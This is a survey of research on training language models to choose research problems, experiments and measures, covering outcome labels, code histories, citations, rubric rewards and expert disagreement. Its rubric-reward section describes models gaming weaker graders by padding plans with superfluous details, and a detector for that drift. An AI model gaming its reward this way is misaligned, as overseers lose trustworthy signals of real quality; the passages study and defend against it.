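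A small calculation shows how the average can rise while the best result stays put. Suppose a safe idea always earns 0.31, and an ambitious idea earns 0.40 one time in twenty and fails otherwise. The ambitious idea averages only 0.02, so training on the average reward will eliminate it. But 128 ambitious ideas include at least one success with probability

$$1-0.95^{128} \approx 0.999.$$

A research group that can run 128 experiments and needs only one good result should choose ambitious ideas. Rewarding the average score therefore teaches bad research judgment in this case, even though each experiment is scored accurately.

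The software that implemented the ideas may be partly responsible. If it could have coded the ambitious ones reliably, they would have scored higher and training might have kept them. Si and colleagues list better learning algorithms and a better implementer among the directions for future work. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), which tests how models choose between research directions, uses this case as a question and treats improving the implementer as the original team's choice. GPT-OSS 120B made the same choice, while Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to fix the learning objective. Si and colleagues did try a penalty for similar ideas and a few other remedies, but they stopped each trial early when they saw no clear gain.

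The experiment only partly tests whether judgment emerges from pursuing a score. The model wrote one idea per attempt and never saw the result before the attempt ended, so it never had to decide how to divide a budget or when to drop a failing direction. The trained model also worked on the same two scored problems throughout.

*REI* (2026) reports a similar collapse for recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, but points to a different cause. Standard reinforcement learning amplified the model's existing preference for a few types of method, and a reward that arrives early favors the quick ones. For example, changing the loss function can raise the metric quickly, while modeling several separate interests for each user may gain less at first but more after further work. In the 40-hour example, this would mean scoring every direction after 4 hours, including those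 that need 20 to show their value.

Training a model to propose ideas doesn't always narrow their range. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) measured how evenly a model's proposals covered seven research paradigms. Its training method raised this coverage from 0.738 to 0.943 for Qwen3-8B. Without a step that swaps in unfamiliar actions early on, coverage was about 0.1 lower. The reported gains are in originality and a citation measure, though, so they don't show that a reward based on experimental scores would preserve variety.

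How much the loss of variety matters on a scored task is less clear. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, ran existing research agents on eight machine-learning problems and measured how far apart the agents' successive versions of the code were. They converted each version into a vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ and computed the average distance from the mean vector $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert \mathbf{e}_t-\bar{\mathbf{e}}\rVert_2$$

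On several of the problems, a larger $D$ went with a larger improvement. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites earlier work by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its results on MLE-bench. Both findings are correlations, and a more capable agent might have more varied ideas and also score better for other reasons.

Narrowing a search can also be good judgment, since a sensible researcher with a limited budget would try many methods and then concentrate on one that works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of AI agents searched for training methods that reduce known faults in language models, with a score for each fault. The analysis sorted every proposed method into one of seven to ten families and tracked how evenly recent proposals were spread over them. Most of the ten runs settled on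 a single family partway through, while the runs on privacy, faithfulness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score) kept exploring to the end. On average, the later, more uniform phase contributed about the last fifth of the final score.

An agent that narrows its search within one run can search broadly again on the next problem. When training narrows the ideas, the change is in the model's weights and may carry over to other problems. Si and colleagues also used their scores without changing any weights. They put earlier ideas and results into the model's instructions and asked for either improved combinations or something completely new, gradually asking for more combinations. Within ten rounds, this search raised accuracy on the math problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student reached on the same assignment in a Stanford course. On the language-model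 problem, it cut the training time needed to reach a fixed error from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced the 69.4% result. It found that a plainer version of the algorithm outperformed the standard one in this set-up, then spent the following rounds tuning it. About 41% of its ideas were adjustments to existing settings, compared with 4 to 5% for Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5, whose more elaborate proposals reached at most 61.6%. Recognizing an unexpected finding and building on it is part of research judgment, and here it led to a higher score. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet already had this ability before the task, and its results soon stopped improving. The search also used stronger models than the training did, so the comparison doesn't show that searching is better than training in general.

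### Transfer to other scored tasks

A stronger case for emergence would need evidence that skills learned on one kind of task transfer to another. Two projects from 2026 trained agents on one set of scored tasks and tested them on different ones.

*ML-AutoResearch* trained smaller models to imitate 17,000 runs on its generated tasks, filtered from about 34,000 that were mostly by GPT-5. The metric affected training only by helping to decide which runs to keep. On MLGym, a benchmark with the same format as the training tasks, the main score rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion one and 5.9% for the 14-billion one. The trained models also improved on MLAgentBench, which has different code and objectives. On a third benchmark, which involved tuning the settings of a small language model, they did about 5% better than the same models without this training. Only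 6 of the 555 training tasks had descriptions that closely resembled any task in the first two benchmarks.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could refine a solution over several turns. They divided MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle competitions, into training and test tasks, and added a second benchmark, DSBench, that shared no tasks with the training set. The reward was the percentile a solution would have reached on the competition's real leaderboard. The table gives average results for both projects before and after training.

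| Training | Model size | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ML-AutoResearch* | 4B | MLAgentBench (normalized score) | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| | 8B | MLAgentBench | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 14B | MLAgentBench | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Yang, Sarwar and colleagues | 4B | MLE-Dojo test tasks (percentile) | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| | 9B | MLE-Dojo test tasks | 9.6 | 18.8 |
| | 4B | DSBench (percentile) | 17.1 | 25.7 |
| | 9B | DSBench | 23.9 | 31.2 |

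Some of the MLAgentBench gains are uncertain. The 8B model's score of 0.22, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.21 over three repetitions. The reinforcement learning results are more consistent and show that practice on some competitions helps with others.

The second project also tried to avoid running so many experiments. An untrained copy of the agent's model read each solution and predicted how well it would do. Training the 4B agent on these predictions alone raised its average on the MLE-Dojo test tasks from 7.3 to 12.9. Running about a tenth of the experiments and using the results to correct the predictions raised it to 16.4, with a third of the computing time of ordinary reinforcement learning. Apparently the model could somewhat tell better solutions from worse ones before the scored training, an ability a researcher needs when choosing an experiment.

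All the test tasks in both projects had a given problem and metric. None of the 2026 studies discussed so far that trained agents on scored tasks, including those by Si and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, then tested the agents on unscored ones.

A higher final score also doesn't show which decisions improved, because an agent may write fewer bugs without choosing better experiments. Neither transfer project used TasteVal or a similar test to distinguish between these two improvements.

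*ML-AutoResearch* offers some evidence on behavior. Its untrained models failed mostly by repeating edits that didn't help until they ran out of turns. The trained models left these loops and tried something else, and their most common failure became submitting a file in the wrong format. Leaving a loop is a modest form of abandoning an approach, and the models also did it on tasks they hadn't trained on. But they learned it by copying runs in which GPT-5, a stronger model, already did it, so the habit did not have to emerge from the score.

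## The case for a separate training signal

In the example with 40 GPU-hours, an agent that drops one failed direction in ten learns almost nothing from its final score about dropping more of them. The slope of its success rate with respect to $d$, the probability of dropping a failure, is about 0.03. If the developer instead gives a reward of 1 each time the agent drops a direction that has visibly failed, and 0 each time it carries on, the average reward per failure is $d$. Its slope is 1 at every value of $d$, so the training signal for dropping failures is more than thirty times as strong. The final score has a slope of exactly zero with respect to the preference between problems A and B, so any label that favors B is an improvement.

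This is the main reason to attach a signal to the decisions themselves. Another is that an agent can propose far more experiments than anyone can afford to run, so a model that ranks proposals in advance would be useful even if the agent's judgment never improved.

Labels for this signal are hard to find. In the 40-hour example, a failure was visible after 4 hours, but nobody can know in advance that B is worth ten times as much as A. Developers have looked for labels in the results of past experiments, the version histories of research code, citation counts, and grading criteria extracted from papers.

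### Learning from a comparison

Many of these labels are comparisons, because it is easier to tell which of two ideas did better than to say how good either one is. The standard way to learn from comparisons uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$, and the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ is

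$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

If the label favors option $w$ over option $l$, the pairwise preference loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_w - s_l),$$

and training changes the model so that this loss falls.

Suppose a model compares two of the charity researcher's options. It gives the general similarity model a score of 0.8 and the negation question a score of 0.2, but the label favors negation. The model had given that outcome a probability of $\sigma(-0.6) \approx 0.35$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.35 \approx 1.04$. The slope of the loss is $-0.65$ for the winner's score and $+0.65$ for the loser's. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores themselves therefore moves negation up to 0.85 and the similarity model down to 0.15. The probability of the right answer is now 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Had the model already given the right answer a probability of 95%, the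 same step would have moved each score by only 0.05. (In a real model the step changes the weights, so the scores of other projects move too. That is how the model can learn something general from single pairs.)

The loss uses only the order of the two options, so a label that puts B above A leaves out the factor of ten, which matters if B is also the harder problem.

### Results of past experiments

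The most obvious label is the experiment's result. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took such labels from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that collected published results on machine-learning benchmarks. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from its leaderboards for language tasks. Each pair comes with a description of the benchmark's goal and a label marking the idea that scored higher. They had a language model describe the ideas, instructed it to leave out results, names and dates, and checked the test pairs by hand.

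They trained Qwen3-8B to output the label. Their loss is similar to the one above, except that the model reads both ideas together and directly gives the probability that the first is better. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5, without this training, reached 61.1%. Part of the rise came from learning to ignore the order, since the model initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing separately in each order. But a model that ignored the order and otherwise guessed would get 50%, so the trained model had also learned something about the ideas.

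Less of this carried over to other fields. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 45.7%, the best variant trained with reinforcement learning scored 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The trained models answered more than 85% of the main test pairs consistently. If they were about as consistent here, guessing would have scored around 43%, so these results are weak evidence of transfer. But the same variant scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs from various domains that another team assembled, compared with 51.4% for that team's system, which used GPT-4.1 and could look up papers.

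The trained models also tended to pick the more recently published idea when the gap between two ideas was large. One variant began giving "more recent" as a reason for its choices, although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues point out that recent ideas are often stronger, so recency is a reasonable basis for forecasts about old papers, but it doesn't help an agent whose candidates are all new.

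Another variant was trained with reinforcement learning alone, with a large reward for the right label and a small one for the format. Partway through training, it stopped writing reasoning. When the researchers penalized short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict. Outcome labels can evidently improve a model's verdicts without teaching it to give reasons that a researcher could check.

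Doing research takes more than predicting leaderboard results. *AI Research Preference Models* tests whether this kind of judgment helps an agent while it works. Its preference models are ordinary language models, prompted to compare candidates without further training. At each step the agent writes 15 modified versions of its current program. The preference model picks one in a knockout tournament, taking into account how earlier programs scored, and only the winner runs. One version of the preference model only reads and reasons, while the other first spends five minutes on small pilot experiments.

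On AIRS-Bench, the agent's average normalized score was 0.684 with random picks, 0.711 with the preference model that only reads, and 0.729 with the one that uses pilot experiments. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, which is 0.064 above random picks. The reading-only model achieved about 40% of that gain, and the model with pilot experiments achieved about 70%. The evidence that either model improves on random picks isn't strong, though, because a run with either one had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and both 95% confidence intervals start barely above 50%.

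A separate test used 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better program in 65 to 67% of the pairs by reading alone. Five minutes of pilot experiments gave 78.5% accuracy, and four hours gave 84.0%. In this test, a quick experiment was a better guide than the strongest models' reading of the code, and one would expect the same with human researchers.

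Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, also kept the weights fixed, but gave the model records of real experiments to read. They collected 2,653 experiments in nine settings, from pretraining small language models to making a finished model run faster. Each record describes a change to the standard set-up and how much it improved the setting's metric. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the effects of changes it had not seen. The Spearman correlation between predicted and real gains averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other pretraining settings helped less, but still raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

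Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, and the weakest model with records of past outcomes (0.64) did better than the strongest model without them (0.62). The records therefore contain information that current models lack; otherwise there would be little point in training on them. Wang and colleagues say such training is their long-term goal. In a search limited to 24 experiments, records from the same setting raised the best gain by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

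Results from other settings can mislead a method that doesn't account for what each experiment does. A simple statistical method that averaged the results of similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help in one setting, because such changes had mostly helped in others. The variant made results worse because that setting already used Muon. Claude, without any records of past experiments, predicted almost exactly how much worse they would be.

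All three projects fix the problem and the score before any comparison starts. Mule and colleagues include the benchmark's goal in every question and never pair ideas from different benchmarks. Each setting in the experiments Wang and colleagues collected has its own metric, as does each AIRS-Bench task. A model that had learned these labels perfectly could predict for the charity researcher which training method would best match the SICK ratings, but not whether matching them was worth her time. The labels cover experiment choice, but they cover abandonment only in the sense of passing over a candidate. They may also help an agent notice surprising results, because a forecast gives it an expectation to compare with the outcome (a developer could even reward the mismatch).

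### Judging a decision by its outcome

Labels based on outcomes are prone to hindsight because they depend on how a decision turned out, not on what the researcher could have known. In the earlier example, a safe idea always earns 0.31, while an ambitious one earns 0.40 one time in twenty and otherwise fails. The safe idea wins 95% of single comparisons, so the pairwise loss is lowest when its score is higher by $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. The gap would be the same if the rare success earned 40 instead of 0.40. Wang and colleagues have their model predict the median gain, and the median result of the ambitious idea is failure. Either method would be a bad guide for a group that can run 128 experiments and needs one good result.

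*AI Research Preference Models* tries to credit ideas that start badly and improve later. In its test on pairs of programs, the better program is the one that reached the higher score, either itself or through a later revision. However, the search that produced the data kept revising whichever program was ahead. Suppose two programs are equally promising, but one gets ten revisions and the other gets one. If all eleven revisions are equally likely to score highest, the first program is labeled better ten times in eleven. The paper acknowledges this bias and bases its main claims on the complete runs.

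Judgments made in hindsight can also draw on information that did not exist when the researcher had to decide. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two models. The "student" judges research proposals, mainly in quantum research, from the proposal and the literature available at the time. The "teacher" also has access to later evidence, such as follow-up papers and citations. It uses the student's mistakes to revise the student's written instructions, for example by requiring more support for claims of novelty. A screening step rejects any instruction that reveals an outcome, and a revision stays only if it improves the student's judgments on proposals held back for testing.

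This keeps later information out of the student's judgments, but it can't remove luck. If a sound proposal happens to fail, the student's high rating can still look like a mistake.

### Records of what researchers decided

A different approach is to learn from the choices researchers made during a project, which finished papers mostly leave out. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, looked for these choices in the version histories of research code. Programmers usually keep code in a Git repository, which records each saved change, called a commit, with its date.

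ResearchTrails is a dataset of 599 research projects, drawn from about 15,000 papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Repositories were found for about 5,000 of the papers, but most had too little history from before publication, since many researchers upload their code only at the end. A language model read each remaining project's commits in order and grouped them into research decisions. For example, it might group a changed routing component, an updated training script and some new plots into a decision to test a new way of routing. Every decision had to cite code from the repository.

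The result was 13,271 decisions. About half concern experiments, 39% the method itself, and 9% tests of what each part of a method contributes. Each decision also has a label for its outcome. About 76% were still in effect at the end, 12% had been replaced by a later decision, and 12% had disappeared without a replacement.

Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict each decision from the ones before it. The loss for a project is

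$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid p, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the initial instruction and $a_t$ is the text of decision $t$. They followed this with reinforcement learning. A second model compared the predicted decision with the real one and gave up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for the same kind of action, such as adding or replacing something. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4 on projects held back for testing.

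They also tested, without training a model, whether such histories teach more than final papers do. Claude Opus 5 wrote general advice based on 19 projects, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the advice to predict the next decision in 134 other projects. The table gives Flash-Lite's scores on the same 4-point scale.

| Source of the advice | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
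| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Decisions in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Decisions in their real order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

Advice drawn from final papers was on average no better than no advice. Decisions in shuffled order barely helped either, although they included the ideas that never reached a paper. The benefit apparently came from knowing the order of the decisions. This supports the view that papers omit something a research agent could use. Gong and colleagues did not train one model on histories and another on papers, so it is unknown whether the advantage would carry over to training.

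Training on this signal risks teaching a model to imitate habits that were never good decisions. The loss treats every decision alike, including the quarter or so that the researchers later replaced or removed. During reinforcement learning, a model gets a lower reward for avoiding a dead end than for following the researchers into it.

Giving less weight to abandoned decisions would bring back the problem of hindsight, since an idea that failed may still have been worth trying. A decision can also survive for reasons other than its quality. For example, sentence-similarity researchers may report correlation with the SICK ratings simply because everyone else does, and the measure would then count as retained in project after project.

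ResearchTrails covers the choice of measure, which the outcome labels presuppose, because many of its decisions are about which datasets and comparisons to use. It also covers decisions to abandon a method. It doesn't cover choosing a problem or abandoning a whole question, because its histories begin after the researchers had chosen a project and all end in a conference paper.

The dataset covers surprising results less well than it appears to. The software that built it kept the code from researchers' notebooks but discarded the output, and for log files it stored little more than the name and whether the file had changed. The charity researcher's history would show that she worked on a training method for eight weeks and then removed it, but not that the gains vanished on sentences outside SICK. A model could learn from many such histories that researchers often drop methods, but the histories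 would rarely include the results that led them to do so.

### Reception by the field

Citations provide a label that bears on the choice of problem itself. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and approximate date, in which one paper has clearly more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the accuracy of the version based on Qwen3-30B, again counting a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly with the papers in both orders.

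| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the first test without special training. Scientific Judge also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member and on pairs with closely matched topics, so it is not just recognizing famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. The gain on peer-review scores is the most encouraging of these results, because reviewers score a paper before it has had time to collect many citations.

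A more serious weakness is that the model's input is an abstract, which usually reports the results. A large improvement reported there shows that the project worked, and nobody has this information when selecting a problem.

*TastyBench*, a small benchmark that its creators describe as an early research update, removes the results. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models. For each paper the creators fitted a straight line to its citations over the first 15 months,

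$$\text{citations}(t) = a + b\,t,$$

and used the slope $b$, called citation velocity, as the measure of a good project. A language model rewrote each abstract as a project idea without its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the ideas in pairs, and an Elo rating, the system used for chess players, turned the comparisons into a ranking.

All three models predicted citation velocity badly, even when prompted to predict nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with a correlation of 0.525, when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. This fits the suspicion that Scientific Judge relies in good part on knowing how a project ended. But *TastyBench* is too small to settle this, the models tested on it weren't trained on citations, and nobody has measured how well humans do on it. Training Scientific Judge on abstracts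 with the results removed would be a better test.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also uses the judge as a reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The model writes several ideas for the same paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas, and $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. After training, three strong language models voted on whether the new ideas had more potential than those of the untrained version, but nobody ran the experiments that the ideas describe. The new ideas won 81.5% of the time, and 73.0% when the judge used for training had not itself been trained on citations. Most of the gain over an even 50% came from training on a language model's opinion. The citations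 added 8.5 points, or 12.5 on papers published after the training period.

Judging papers by citations is likely to confuse popularity with value. Suppose 1,000 researchers work near problem A and 50 work near problem B. A paper on A that is useful to 2% of them collects 20 citations, and a paper on B that is useful to 20% collects 10. The citation label favors the paper on A, although the paper on B was useful to a larger share of its readers. Pairing papers by field and topic reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because some kinds of work are easier to cite than others. *TastyBench* notes that citation velocity favors technical improvements that many other projects can quickly use, and calls it a flawed measure. The charity researcher's finding about the word "not" might keep her field from using a bad dataset and still earn fewer citations than a slightly better similarity model.

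Scientific Judge shows the same tendency when it ranks a paper on an optimization algorithm above one on generating training data. Its explanation is partly that algorithms stay in use longer. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it doesn't show which project was more worth doing. If many agents followed such forecasts, they would also crowd into the same problems, where one more paper adds the least.

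Citations reflect problem selection more directly than the other signals do. They provide almost no information about abandoned questions, and neither Scientific Judge nor *TastyBench* examines how researchers chose their measures or reacted to odd results.

### Rubrics drawn from papers

A published paper can also supply criteria for judging someone else's plan. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, compare their method to an apprenticeship, in which an adviser sets a goal and criticizes the student's plan before any experiment starts. They argue that most science has no simulator or automatic score, and that letting a model learn by trial and error in medicine would be unethical.

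For each paper, a language model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten things that a good plan for that goal must contain. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read to use software tools. Some rubric items repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation, while others add requirements that the goal doesn't state, such as a rule for when to stop revising. In the charity researcher's case, an item might require a test on sentences from outside SICK.

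The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model, which also sees the rubric, grades the plan. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also meets seven general guidelines, which include having a clear rationale and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\text{satisfied items}}{\text{all items}} - \text{penalty},$$

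where the penalty is 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format. The grader can be useful even though it is no stronger than the student, because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one.

Goel and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-30B trained on 6,872 machine-learning goals. Experts spent 225 hours comparing its plans with those of the original model for 100 new goals, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of the comparisons. The average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The skill also transferred between fields, as training on medical papers improved plans for machine-learning goals by 15% when three stronger models graded them.

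Imitation worked much worse than the rubric reward. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to copy reference plans based on the papers lowered the share of rubric items it satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning with rubrics raised it to 29.7%. After imitation training, the model matched the style of the references, including their first word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal.

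This signal mainly trains the model's choice of measure, because a plan has to specify its experiments and how to evaluate them. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave problem selection to humans, who write the goal. Because nobody carries out the plans during training, the model never has to respond to a surprising result or abandon a plan.

The main danger is that the model learns to raise the grader's score without improving its plans. Each of the ten items is worth 0.1, so it helps to add any detail that might satisfy one more item, as long as the plan stays within 750 words. After about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have earned undeserved credit from the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100, but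 even its plans had become more complicated. The experts found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in only 44%. A guideline on cost was supposed to prevent this, but the training grader's scores for efficiency rose while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to detect this kind of drift. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from a different model family score the same answers. The warning signs are a growing gap between the two scores and a growing share of rubric items that only the training grader accepts.

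A stronger grader solves only part of the problem, because the rubric can be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its original version when strong graders used the rubric, but lost to it when similar graders compared the answers without one. A model can satisfy every rubric item while becoming less accurate or less concise. For research plans, the rubric also comes from one paper's solution, so a plan with a better method may miss items that only the paper's method required.

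Goel and colleagues could tell when to stop training because a stronger model was available to check the plans. They point out that a developer training the most capable model has no stronger model to do this and would need human experts instead. In their study, all three experts assigned to a goal preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals.

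## The case that expert judgment gives no single standard to train on

In the study by Goel and colleagues, the experts were unanimous on 33 of the 100 goals, not far above the 25 or so expected from three people tossing coins. Training on expert preferences requires someone to decide which option is better, and figures like these suggest that for many research choices nobody can make that decision for a whole field.

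One argument for this view is that competent researchers can disagree without any of them being wrong, so there is no correct ranking of problems for a model to learn. Another is that a field does better when its members pursue different problems. If so, it would be a mistake to teach every agent the same ranking, even a correct one.

### Why competent researchers disagree

Scientists who accept the same criteria for a good theory can still choose different theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five criteria that scientists broadly share: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. Their choices can differ because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria often conflict.

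Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, so accuracy didn't settle the choice. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming a stationary earth. Copernicus's system was simpler only in the number of circles needed to explain the planets' rough motions, since it used one per planet and Ptolemy's used two. Computing a planet's position took about equal labor in both systems.

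Kuhn was writing about theories that already had evidence for and against them. A researcher choosing a problem has less to go on, and typically weighs its importance, its tractability (how likely she is to solve it) and its novelty. Suppose these criteria rank three of the charity researcher's options as follows:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Negation | What people mean by "similar" | A better general model |
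| Tractability | A better general model | Negation | What people mean by "similar" |
| Novelty | What people mean by "similar" | A better general model | Negation |

Negation beats the question about "similar" on two of the three criteria, that question beats the general model on two, and the general model beats negation on two. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A preference model trained on these comparisons with the pairwise loss would give all three options the same score.

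*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses Okasha's argument that the difficulty is general. The argument relies on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method satisfying certain reasonable conditions can always combine several rankings into one. Kuhn had claimed only that his criteria don't fully determine a choice, but on this argument they can't determine one at all. Scoring each option numerically on each criterion and weighting the criteria does remove the circle, but the result then depends on the weights, and researchers can reasonably differ about those.

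The best problem may also depend on who is choosing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that a scientist should pick a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for him, because either would waste some of his ability. A label recording that an expert was right to choose problem B over problem A might therefore mislead an agent with different strengths.

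### Agreement among ten AI safety researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured disagreement among researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten people with six months to four years of experience in the field judged 135 short research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss.

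Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom the researcher hadn't discussed the proposals with. The table shows how often they agreed; guessing would give 50%.

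| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first judgments agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% only after discussion and only among researchers with strong confidence, and that figure is based on just 58 comparisons. Without the confidence filter, discussion slightly lowered agreement. For the confident researchers, discussion seemed to help more than averaging scores would, since averaging their original scores with their partners' gave only 57% agreement.

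To build a benchmark from these judgments, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. In most of these pairs, the two proposals answer different questions. A few proposals appeared in dozens of pairs, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the set from 166 pairs to 92.

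Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. The higher score matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time, but this figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were removed to satisfy the cap. They also report a more conventional estimate of 83%, which covers only the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person's taste.

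Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why people disagreed. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 32% of them, a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both researchers found the text confusing. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Only this last group clearly fits Kuhn's account. More careful reading could remove much of the first group, and experiments could in principle settle the second.

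Even a team that has thought hard about research proposals can misjudge which ones its colleagues will like. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a language model, chose the two they considered best, and entered them in a real selection meeting without saying where they came from. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### How closely models match the researchers

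Baig and colleagues asked 19 language models to predict which proposal in each of the 92 pairs the researcher had preferred. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, with Kimi K3 at 59%. A score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guesses gets at least 55 of the 92 pairs right (60%) about 4% of the time, so if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score at least that high about half the time. Stronger evidence of skill is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time.

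The wording of the request also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5 got 51% when asked to predict what the researcher had preferred, but 62% when asked for its own opinion.

Some of the models' errors came from not following instructions. Like the researchers, the models were told to judge the proposals on their merits and not on how well they answered the question. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. For five of the strongest models, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

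These five models also weighed the criteria differently from the researchers. When asked separately which proposal was more important, the models gave answers that correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers about novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' overall preferences (0.36 to 0.51) and hardly at all with their own. The models could apparently recognize the novelty that the researchers valued, but they gave it little weight.

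Training on the researchers' labels might change this, but the change would be a correction only if these researchers were right to value novelty so much, and the labels can't show whether they were. Models could also learn the wrong lesson from the labels. When the models read examples of the researchers' judgments, Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations afterward often relied on which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

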